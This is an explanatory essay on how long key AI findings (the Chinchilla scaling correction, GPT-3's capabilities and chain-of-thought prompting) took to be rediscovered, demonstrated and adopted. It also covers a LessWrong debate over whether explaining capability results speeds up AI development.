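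The short gap between them is a poor guide to how hard the explanation was to find. Pearce and Song stress that they identified the main cause using only information in the two original papers, so anyone could have done the same from March 2022, but no one published the explanation for 27 months. People who already had the better rule may not have cared much why the old one was wrong, and an analysis can go undiscovered for a long time when few people have a reason to look for it.

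Lack of compute doesn't explain the delay in correcting OpenAI's rule either. The final experiment by Porian and colleagues took 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the search for good settings took another 2.0 × 10²⁰. The total was about 1/1,600 of Gopher's compute budget. Their experiments also used roughly as much compute as OpenAI's had in 2020. They already knew DeepMind's answer, which made it easier to know what to look for and when they had found it. Still, any laboratory with enough compute to train a model like Gopher had more than enough to check how large the model should be.

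### How the correction has held up

The fitted formula was the weakest part of DeepMind's paper. The paper reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues reconstructed part of the data and estimated new constants.

The difference matters for how badly a model like Gopher lacked data. Putting each set of constants into the formula gives these results:

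| | DeepMind's constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher's extra error from limited size | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gopher's extra error from limited text | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla's extra error from limited size | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Chinchilla's extra error from limited text | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Best model size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |

With DeepMind's constants, the shortage of text added about four times as much to Gopher's loss as its limited size did, but the corrected constants reduce that ratio to about 2.6. The corrected formula also agrees better with DeepMind's other two methods, and it gives an optimal model size almost exactly equal to Chinchilla's. The replication therefore supported the rule but weakened some of the more dramatic conclusions people had drawn from the formula.

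In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes they calculated from the models' dimensions. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately multiplied all the sizes by the same number, the ratio changed but stayed steady as compute grew. Adding the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio drift as compute grew, because the addition was proportionally much larger for small models. Leaving out the embeddings can cause a similar distortion, which helps explain why OpenAI's choice of which parameters to count had such a large effect.

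Developers now often depart from the ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may save money overall by training a smaller model on far more text, since each answer then costs less to produce. DeepMind's result made it easier to estimate how much extra training would make up for a smaller model.

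### Whether other laboratories already knew

If other leading laboratories had found the rule before March 2022, DeepMind's paper did little more than confirm it for them. The main evidence that another laboratory had found it comes from OpenAI. In September 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions at an online meetup with about 250 people, mostly from the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news report on the event, says that he expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to use far more compute, and that he predicted people would be surprised by how much more powerful AI could become without more parameters.

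These remarks fit DeepMind's rule better than OpenAI's published one. DeepMind projected that a model the size of GPT-3 makes the best use of compute when trained with about 12 times as much as GPT-3 was. Under OpenAI's rule, the same increase in compute would have gone with a model about six times as large. A company planning to use far more compute on a model of similar size either was no longer following its own rule or had some other reason to keep the model small.

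OpenAI had other possible reasons, though. A smaller model costs less to run, and OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3. Altman attributed the expected progress to better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning, and the report does not mention a new way to divide compute. The remarks are also second-hand. The Decoder relied on one attendee's written summary, which the attendee took down at Altman's request, and nobody has a recording. One forum commenter wrote that Altman had implied that OpenAI was training a model like GPT-3 for much longer. When questioned, the commenter could not remember whether Altman had implied it or they had inferred it themselves. The remarks are reasonable evidence that OpenAI had stopped treating size as the main goal, but weak evidence that it had found DeepMind's rule.

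People made stronger claims after the paper came out. One forum post from spring 2022 argued that the new rule matched OpenAI's decisions over the previous year, and that OpenAI had very likely noticed that its old rule no longer held. The post adds little evidence, because its author was interpreting the same hints and by then knew the answer. A dated internal document or an account from someone who worked on OpenAI's models would be much better evidence, but the public case for private rediscovery includes neither.

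The models that other laboratories trained are better evidence, and they mostly suggest that those laboratories didn't know the rule. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing on about half a token per parameter. Google had the same owner as DeepMind, but PaLM, which it announced a few days after DeepMind's paper, had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. For the same compute, DeepMind's rule would have suggested about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. That would have given Google a better model that cost much less to run, so it's hard to see why Google would have ignored the rule if it had known it in time.

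In July 2022 Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows language models closely, remarked that nobody had replicated DeepMind's result. His remark is evidence that there was little public confirmation, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI knew. A laboratory that already had the result could have confirmed it quickly, but if it had kept the rule secret, it had no obvious reason to start talking about it. For anyone else, four months was a short time to plan, run and write up such a study.

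At least some major laboratories clearly didn't have the rule, but OpenAI may have. If OpenAI found it by September 2021, it did so at least six months before DeepMind published, which would support the claim that someone else would soon have found the rule anyway. But OpenAI told nobody, and Google went on to train an oversized model.

### The argument on LessWrong

On 31 July 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted *chinchilla's wild implications* on LessWrong, where many people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The post used DeepMind's formula to argue that the supply of text now limited language models much more than their size did, that most recent models were wastefully large, and that nobody clearly knew how much suitable text was left. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, the web version of the replication by Besiroglu's team, described it as a popular post that had drawn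 on DeepMind's results.

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Tom Lieberum asked people not to discuss in public how to fix the shortage of text. He thought it would be good if the shortage made larger language models harder to build. His request didn't cover discussion of what the result meant or whether the analysis was right.

This request was modest, and it usefully distinguished explaining a problem from helping to solve it. But the most obvious solution was already public, since Hoffmann and colleagues had ended their paper by calling for larger, high-quality datasets. Silence on the forum could only have kept less obvious ideas from spreading, such as how to reuse the same text without losing much of the benefit. Researchers were soon working on that too. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published a study of how to scale models when data is limited, starting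 from DeepMind's rule. A forum comment on the subject in 2022 would probably have given researchers less than a year's lead on that paper, and only if someone able to test the idea had read it and acted on it.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, believed that the major laboratories already had DeepMind's result. He still guessed that nostalgebraist's explanation had sped up AI by one to four weeks.

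These beliefs are hard to reconcile. If every major laboratory already knew the rule, the post could have sped up the most advanced work only indirectly, for instance by persuading investors or helping smaller companies compete. Google's PaLM suggests that Raemon was wrong about at least one laboratory, which makes a direct effect more plausible. But by the end of July, DeepMind's paper had been available to Google's researchers for four months. The post would have mattered there only if someone with influence over a large training run had missed or misunderstood the paper and then learned its lesson from the post.

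Raemon's guess of a one-to-four-week speed-up is large for one explanation of a paper that was already public. With the corrected constants, a laboratory that kept Gopher's ratio of text to parameters would have needed about twice Chinchilla's compute to reach the same prediction error. If the largest training budgets double every six months, learning the rule would have saved such a laboratory about six months. One to four weeks is roughly 4% to 15% of that gain. The guess would be less surprising if many engineers had heard of Chinchilla without understanding that it changed how they should train their models.

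nostalgebraist asked for the mechanism, meaning an account of how the post could have led anyone to build a stronger system sooner. The post mostly restated published work, and nostalgebraist expected serious researchers in the field to have understood that work at least as well already.

It was fair to ask for a mechanism, because the post could only speed things up by changing somebody's decision. The assumption about serious researchers is less certain. Many of them had read OpenAI's 2020 paper, including its warning that the formulas would contradict each other, yet laboratories followed the rule for two more years. The information needed to explain OpenAI's mistake was public for more than two years before anyone published the explanation. Experts can miss the implications of a paper they have access to, and a clear explanation can draw their attention to them. The post could therefore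 have had an effect, but showing that it did would require finding a training run that changed because of it.

nostalgebraist also warned that silence would leave safety researchers with false beliefs. People who talk mainly to each other, and withhold their ideas from those who build AI systems, don't find out which of the ideas are wrong or already well known. According to nostalgebraist, readers of the forum were still treating the number of parameters as a measure of how capable a model was.

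The history of the scaling rules supports this concern. Someone who judged models by their size would have thought Chinchilla was a step backwards from Gopher, and someone who forecast progress from OpenAI's rule would have expected enormous models and relatively little demand for text. The post itself is a more complicated example, because it helped to spread a mistaken estimate along with a correct rule. It relied on DeepMind's constants, which exaggerated how much the shortage of text had held models back. Other researchers could correct that estimate in 2024 because DeepMind had published its work, but by then the post had been public for 20 months.

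The warning supports explaining DeepMind's result more than it supports proposing ways around the shortage of text, and Lieberum had objected only to the proposals. Someone with an untested idea for getting more from the available data could have found out whether it was mistaken or obvious by asking one or two experienced researchers privately, without sharing it with everyone who read the forum.

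Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, replied that the chance of harm had to be weighed against the benefit of posting, so it wasn't enough to call the harm unlikely. A small chance of losing several weeks could be a good reason to keep quiet if readers gained almost nothing, but a poor one if they gained a much better understanding of where AI was heading.

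Bensinger was right about this, but the same test applies to the benefits. Correcting the forecasts of people who study AI risk is valuable only if it changes their decisions, and such changes are as hard to trace as a blog post's effect on a training run. Raemon had put a number on the harm, but the comparison Bensinger wanted also required an estimate of what safety researchers did better because they had read the post.

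## GPT-3, a result that others did not reach independently

Raemon's estimate of one to four weeks was a guess in a comment thread. Ben Cottier, a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, put much more work into a similar estimate for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in a paper on 28 May 2020. He spent about 500 hours, mostly in 2022, studying how models like GPT-3 had spread from one developer to another. He concluded in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that independent discovery had played no significant part in that spread. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months to reach either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

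GPT-3 had a similar design to OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many parameters. Its size made it useful in a new way, through in-context learning: it could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Anyone could have had the idea of building a bigger model, but OpenAI found that a model this big was worth the millions of dollars it cost.

### Counting the models that followed

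Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it learned by predicting the next token, used all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, since a developer can waste compute. By September 2022 he had found 13 such models, including GPT-3. He studied nine models closely, including two that did not meet the definition but helped him understand failed or weaker attempts. He worked mainly from public sources and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

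The definition leaves out sparse models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. These can have far more parameters for the same computation, and Google researchers published one with over a trillion in January 2021. Including sparse models would make Google look closer to the idea that larger models perform better, but not much closer to matching GPT-3, because the sparse models of that time used less compute than GPT-3.

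Nine of the GPT-3-like models appeared between GPT-3 and May 2022, and Cottier classed them all as incremental research. DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM were larger than GPT-3, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs gave its model a bigger vocabulary. Then Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier counted a replication as successful if it scored within 2% of the original on the same tests, and OPT-175B only just qualified. In January 2023 he added a note that the model was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, so a true replication took longer than 23 months.

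### Whether anyone else was close

Some of Cottier's evidence suggests that another group might soon have built a model like GPT-3. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thought a developer already training models of GPT-2's size could just about have prepared, trained and written up a much larger one in that time. But such a developer would have been acting on OpenAI's findings, so its model would have been only partly an independent discovery.

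DeepMind is a better candidate for independent discovery. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there and the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that the lab began work on scaling up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019. The aim was to use the models in methods for keeping AI systems under human supervision.

People at OpenAI also worried that someone else might publish a similar result before they did. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2022), an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, quotes a senior member of the company who said that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out". The same person described the wait as nerve-racking, because it would be very damaging if a rival published first. This shows that OpenAI's staff felt they were in a race but could not see how far along anyone else was.

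The evidence that no rival was close to building a similar model is stronger. Irving also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind, which suggests that the laboratory would have built its own model later without it. The next public model of the kind was HyperClova, a Korean-language model that the internet company Naver announced in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. Meta later took about 78 days from starting its project to having a trained model, so a rival that was well advanced in May 2020 would probably have announced its model before Naver did. Cottier wasn't even sure that HyperClova was as capable as GPT-3, because estimates of its training compute differed by a factor of ten.

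A rival might instead have been close to the same result when it saw OpenAI's paper, and held back its own to avoid looking like a follower. Cottier thought this less than 50% likely, because such a developer would have done some extra work and published something more original within six months, and nobody did. That reasoning is weak, because DeepMind kept a finished model to itself for a year.

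Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that somebody else would "inevitably" have reached the same scale, but could not make an educated guess about when.

### Gopher's hidden year

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing very large models on many tasks, especially specialised questions about science and the humanities. Judging by the papers' dates, DeepMind took 18 months to overtake GPT-3.

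DeepMind had finished much earlier. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates the model to December 2020 and reports that it was trained for 920 hours in November and December of that year. DeepMind therefore had a better model about seven months after OpenAI's paper.

| Date | Event | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 (Cottier's guess) | OpenAI finishes training GPT-3 | −7 |
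| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes its scaling laws | −4 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | 0 |
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher | 7 |
| May 2021 | Naver announces HyperClova | 12 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper | 18 |
| April 2022 | Google announces PaLM | 22 |
| May 2022 | Meta publishes OPT-175B | 23 |

Secrecy also obscures the order in which models were developed. At least five models that met Cottier's definition became public between the GPT-3 paper and the Gopher paper, but as far as he knew, DeepMind finished training Gopher before any of them had been fully trained. Judging by publication dates alone, several developers followed GPT-3 before DeepMind did, when DeepMind was probably the first.

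DeepMind's researchers knew about GPT-3 before they trained Gopher, so even the seven-month gap is not a rediscovery gap. Rae and colleagues described GPT-3 in their introduction as the model that had achieved in practice the gains that scaling laws predicted. They trained Gopher on the same amount of text as GPT-3. They gathered the web pages and computer code for its training data in November 2020, the month training began, so much of the preparation came after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind's earlier work on scaling probably helped it to move faster than anyone else, and Cottier thought its pace unusual for such a large step. But Gopher's date does not show when DeepMind would have trained a model of that size without the news from OpenAI.

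If OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, as Cottier guessed, it disclosed the model seven months later. No other group is known to have trained a comparable model in that time. Cottier suspected that laboratories sometimes share information privately, and people at two or more leading developers agreed, so even if another group had trained such a model, its work might not have been fully independent.

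Cottier also estimated how much of each delay was avoidable. He allowed about three months for testing a model and writing the paper, so OpenAI could have published four months earlier and DeepMind nine months earlier. Both figures depend on that allowance, and the GPT-3 figure also depends on his guess about when training ended.

Cottier thought that OpenAI and DeepMind had both waited to publish partly to keep others from getting a powerful model too soon. For GPT-3, he relied on the OpenAI staff member in Shevlane's thesis, who described the delay as one way the company could address the risks of more advanced AI. The evidence for Gopher is less direct. Irving had said that DeepMind withheld the model's code, data and parameters to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier speculated that the same concern had delayed the paper. He believed that both delays had significantly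 slowed other developers but did not estimate by how much.

### Where the six months comes from

Cottier began with a different question: when would experts have expected a model like GPT-3, if they had been asked just before it appeared? He combined three answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date, in months after the GPT-3 paper | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 | 30% |
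| Upper range of that growth | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% |

The first row is a weighted average of five ways to extend past trends, whose results ranged from 9 to 75 months. For the second row, Cottier noticed that the most expensive models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend, so he calculated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020. The researcher in the third row, who worked at an AI safety laboratory, thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards large language models about a year early.

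The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. It depends heavily on the two-month figure, since the other two average about 20 months. Cottier had a good reason to give that figure the most weight, because GPT-3 was a leading model and he wanted to know when the next leading model would match it. But he read the date off a graph, and a compute trend can't show whether anyone would have chosen to spend that much on predicting text. He thought GPT-3 had come early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for it.

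He then reduced the 11 months to six, because Turc had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and because he thought the trends didn't fully capture the growing interest in language models since 2018. He also widened the interval to 1–18 months, because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning. The final figure is a judgement based on a few graphs and the comments of three people who had worked on language models.

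Cottier used the six-month figure both for how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models and for how long another developer would have taken to match GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published. Gopher's dates make it hard for both to be six months.

If independent rediscovery had taken six months from the paper's publication, another developer would have matched GPT-3 without the paper's help by about November 2020. DeepMind, the fastest known follower, had that help and finished Gopher in December 2020. If GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished in June 2021, 13 months after the paper and 20 months after OpenAI probably finished training. Gopher took nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3, so DeepMind might have matched GPT-3 somewhat earlier with a smaller model. An undisclosed model at another company could also shorten the wait.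 Unless there was such a model, a wait of about a year from publication fits the evidence better than six months, and it is well within Cottier's interval.

He also gave the same estimate for GPT-3's capabilities and for the scaling laws, although GPT-3's capabilities were harder to discover. Rosenfeld's group published a formula linking error to model size and the amount of data four months before OpenAI did. Testing such a formula on small models is cheap, but only a few organisations could afford to train a model of GPT-3's size and find out what it could do.

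### What the news changed

According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published, but they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictable the gains from scaling were. They learned this from OpenAI's paper and went on to build Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. In this case, learning about the result helped the strongest competitors more than the details of the method did.

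A published result only helps labs that pay attention to it. DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3 in seven months, while Google took about 18 by Cottier's estimate, even though both belonged to Alphabet and could read the same paper. Cottier attributed the difference mainly to how interested each already was in scaling language models.

Reproducing GPT-3 took money and expertise as well as knowledge of the result. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million, and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total to about $49 million. By 2022 Meta could do the final run for about $1.7 million and the whole project for about $6 million, largely because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Most universities and small companies could not afford even that, and they also lacked people who knew how to split a model across hundreds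 of chips and work out why a training run had gone wrong. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, nobody had publicly produced a comparable model without the involvement of an AI company with more than $10 million.

Published details saved EleutherAI, a non-profit group, some time when it tried to replicate GPT-3, but they could not make up for a shortage of chips. The group copied many of the training settings from OpenAI's paper because it couldn't afford to search for its own. A cloud computing company lent it chips for free but did not have enough, and in February 2022 the group released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier's estimates of the time saved by copying the settings are rough, with a month given in one part of his study and two weeks in another. He also thought that EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner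 if OpenAI had published its training code, while Meta would have saved only two weeks.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor that made these models easier or more likely to be built. OpenAI's staff had tried to avoid that publicity by deliberately writing a dull paper that discussed the model's weaknesses and publishing it without the blog post that usually accompanied a major result. For about six weeks, few people searched for GPT-3 on Google.

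Then early users of OpenAI's paid service began to post examples of what the model could do. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July 2020. The rate rose from almost nothing to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular tweets showed the model writing working software. Google searches peaked in the same period. The technical results had been in the paper since May, but the demonstrations were much easier to understand and reached people who would never have read the paper.

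Cottier could not establish how much of DeepMind's and Google's speed-up came from the paper, from the later excitement or from private knowledge of OpenAI's work, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have achieved by withholding only the paper. If the company had still sold access to GPT-3, its rivals would have seen that a very capable language model was possible, and might have guessed from OpenAI's earlier work that size was the main reason.

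### What people at DeepMind later said

Cottier finished his research before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he could only estimate from outside what DeepMind's leaders were thinking in 2020. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had much better access. For his 2026 biography of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, he spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

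According to a summary of an interview with Mallaby (Rosa Del Mar, 2026), Hassabis had doubted that language models could lead to general intelligence, because they had no contact with the world that words describe. GPT-3's performance made him reconsider. DeepMind had also given language a low priority after Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, while OpenAI quickly applied it to text.

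This is a second-hand account of events several years earlier, but it supports Cottier's view that DeepMind lacked conviction more than resources. It also fits Irving's account, because a group inside DeepMind could have been scaling up language models since late 2019 while the head of the company remained unconvinced that they deserved a large share of its computing power. In that case, the date when DeepMind's researchers first had the idea would be a poor guide to when the company would have paid for Gopher.

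The result may seem more obvious now than it did then. One person quoted in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* says that training on trillions of words could easily have produced something "pathetic", and that they would have expected that.

ChatGPT later had a similar effect on a larger scale. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, recounts that ChatGPT's success in 2022 led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to declare a "code red" and demand that DeepMind build a large language model, which became Gemini. Google already knew that large language models worked, since it had announced PaLM by then, but ChatGPT's popularity changed what its leaders were willing to prioritize.

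According to Mallaby, observers judged Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 to be better than OpenAI's model by late 2025. Google had taken the lead about three years after ChatGPT alarmed it, and its engineers could use and study OpenAI's products throughout. Lags like this measure how quickly a company can catch up with a rival whose success it has seen, so they are not rediscovery gaps.

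## Chain-of-thought prompting, found many times before it spread

GPT-3's early users quickly got it to do things that OpenAI's paper had not reported. One of their techniques, now called chain-of-thought prompting, leads a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a similar question and its answer. When that sample answer gave only the final number, the model answered 27. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

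Writing out the steps helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A model that answers immediately must solve the whole problem before it writes the first token. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, the 3 becomes part of its input, and only an easy addition remains.

Several people found chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release. Researchers published systematic measurements of it about a year and a half later, and most users heard of it only after that.

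### Games, tweets and forum posts in 2020

Many people who wanted to try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 were still waiting for OpenAI to give them access. Some used AI Dungeon instead, a text adventure game whose paid version ran on a form of GPT-3 called Dragon. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of the game and of OpenAI's service discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3 could solve simple multiplication problems, most of which it otherwise failed, if the user set up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem step by step.

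Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* collects the surviving evidence. Players on the anonymous message board 4chan posted screenshots of characters reasoning step by step, including Holo the Wise Wolf. On 17 July, 50 days after OpenAI's paper, the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted similar experiments. The story reached a wide audience only in April 2026, when *The Atlantic* credited 4chan gamers with inventing AI reasoning by accident.

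Zachary Robertson's LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020) recounts how he coaxed GPT-3 into describing a two-part procedure for adding up a list of numbers. He then ran two conversations, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep a running total. This worked for small numbers but poorly for larger ones. Robertson almost gave up several times while looking for the right prompts, and a reader who tried the same approach got much worse results.

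A programmer called blixt found a different version. He wrote a few sample questions and answers in which each answer began with a thought in parentheses. GPT-3 continued the pattern, and blixt thought this made its answers more accurate. Someone replied suggesting an experiment to see whether accuracy changed when the reasoning came after the answer instead of before it. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

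At least one enthusiast, Matt Brockman, measured how well prompts of this kind worked. He reported a score of 69% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's paper had reported a score below chance. *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, an undated blog post, cites Brockman's work and adds the example of whether a set of legal compliance tools would be a good product to sell to a startup. GPT-3 gave "no", the answer the post treats as correct, a probability of 42%. This rose to 88% when the prompt asked for a reason first.

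These discoveries were not all independent. Enthusiasts discussed the technique widely, and several of the first people to find it were playing the same game. But Robertson, who called the idea unoriginal, knew of no earlier implementation, and blixt's parentheses look little like the dialogues on 4chan. At least two or three people probably found the technique independently, days or weeks apart.

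### From a phrase to a measurement

The technique appeared in a research paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, in February 2021. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid for the technique and improved on the earlier demonstrations, in which a person had guided GPT-3 through the problem. They argued that for many tasks a general phrase would do, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." To explain why, they compared the written steps to the scratch paper that people use in exams.

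They did not measure how well the phrase worked. They ran a benchmark test only on French-to-English translation, citing a lack of time and money. Their arithmetic example was also unpersuasive. They defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)), and GPT-3 wrote out some steps but arrived at 27 instead of 81.

In late 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, most of them at Google, published measurements of the technique in *Show Your Work*. They trained language models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" on tasks ranging from adding long numbers to working out what a computer program would do when run. They reported dramatic improvements, and found that models could also use a scratchpad after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

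Wei's team, also at Google, gave the method its current name in January 2022 and showed that it needed no training. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and put them before each question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. The PaLM figures must come from a revised version of the paper, because Google didn't announce PaLM until April.

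Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it more computation but no reasoning steps. It did about as well as with ordinary prompting. They then put the reasoning after the answer, the experiment suggested to blixt in 2020, and again found almost no improvement. The model therefore seemed to be using the steps to reach its answer. The team also read 50 solutions with correct answers and found the reasoning sound in all but two.

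Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the worked examples were not essential either. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for a final answer. The table gives their results for a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems that also take several steps.

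| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On arithmetic, the phrase helped far more than eight ordinary examples did, but it did not help on common-sense questions.

The dates of these papers are weak evidence of how long an independent measurement would have taken. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and Wei's, so one team could learn from the other before either published. Kojima's group started from Wei's method and also cited Reynolds and McDonell, who had published a similar phrase 15 months earlier.

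### Christiano's inference

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-3. In 2023 he noted that people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. He concluded that ideas like this depend little on any one person, so publishing information about what models can do, which might inspire such ideas, matters less than people fear. This was one of several reasons he gave for sharing evaluations of AI systems.

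The record supports his account of the discovery. He had written in 2016 about systems that would solve hard problems by reasoning in steps, and he was in a good position to know what OpenAI's staff had discussed, although he gave no details. But before GPT-3 existed, they could only have proposed the technique, because they had no such model to test it on.

His inference is weaker, because many people can have an idea without changing what the rest of the field does. Three events have to happen, each with its own date: the method's discovery, a demonstration of how well it works that others can check, and its adoption into routine use by people who had no part in finding it.

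| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Players and other early users get GPT-3 to solve problems in steps | Discovery |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell publish a general phrase, with no score for it | Discovery, now with an explanation |
| Late 2021 | Nye and colleagues measure the benefit of a scratchpad | Demonstration |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues measure the benefit of worked examples in the prompt | Demonstration |
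| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues measure the benefit of a single phrase | Demonstration |
| September 2022 | OpenAI recommends the method to its customers | Adoption |

Wei's paper came about 18 months after the first discoveries, but OpenAI's recommendation followed less than eight months later. The forum posts and screenshots had been public all along. Brockman's test shows that a hobbyist could produce a benchmark score in 2020, but one score on an obscure test of word meanings persuaded few people.

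The later papers did, and their influence is easy to trace. On OpenAI's user forum, the thread *Zero-shot perfection with Prompt "Let’s think step by step"* presented the phrase in 2022 as a discovery by scientists in Tokyo. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) followed on 12 September. In January 2023 another forum user, Dent (2023), passed on its advice and added that the phrase raised accuracy on maths problems from 18% to 79%. Those are the rounded MultiArith scores from Kojima's paper, so the paper's results were spreading with the phrase. That month the programmer Willison (2023) called the phrase "notoriously successful".

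Researchers also tend to credit the people who demonstrated the method. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Wei's team with proposing chain-of-thought prompting, after Nye's work on scratchpads. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) traces scratchpads to Nye's group. A historian who relied on these credits would date the discovery almost a year and a half too late. Matuschak makes a related point about safety in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, writing that a year and a half after OpenAI released GPT-3, "we" discovered that it was much more capable than anyone had thought. Some people on 4chan already knew, but this did not help anyone trying to judge whether the model was safe to release.

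### Whether better models would have been enough

Christiano thought chain-of-thought prompting spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. If he was right, it spread in 2022 because models had improved, and the papers happened to appear at the same time.

Good evidence supports part of this. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all five right only 59% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 95%. Gwern uses this calculation to explain why small models gain so little from writing out their steps. Wei's team found that the method helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and in the summer of 2020 GPT-3 was the only model of that size that outsiders could use. Kojima's group also tested a version that had been trained further, on data from as late as June 2021,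 so AI Dungeon's players could not have got the same results. Reynolds and McDonell's wrong answer and Robertson's frustration suggest that the original GPT-3 was barely good enough.

Access was also an obstacle. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat one of OpenAI's translation tests in full because of limits on how they could use the model.

But neither obstacle explains what happened at DeepMind, which had Gopher from December 2020. Kojima and colleagues and Wei's team both cite the Gopher paper, published a year later, as evidence that even very large models struggled with multi-step problems. Gopher was well above the size at which Wei's team saw gains, and DeepMind's researchers did not need anyone's permission to use it. They probably didn't know about the technique, since a method that could more than double a large model's score on maths problems would have been worth reporting,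 though they may have known and left it out.

OpenAI's customers are another exception. Kojima's group ran its experiments through the service they used, so those customers already had a model that could go from 18% to 79%. The people in the forum thread started using the phrase because they had heard about the paper, and they did not have to wait for a better model.

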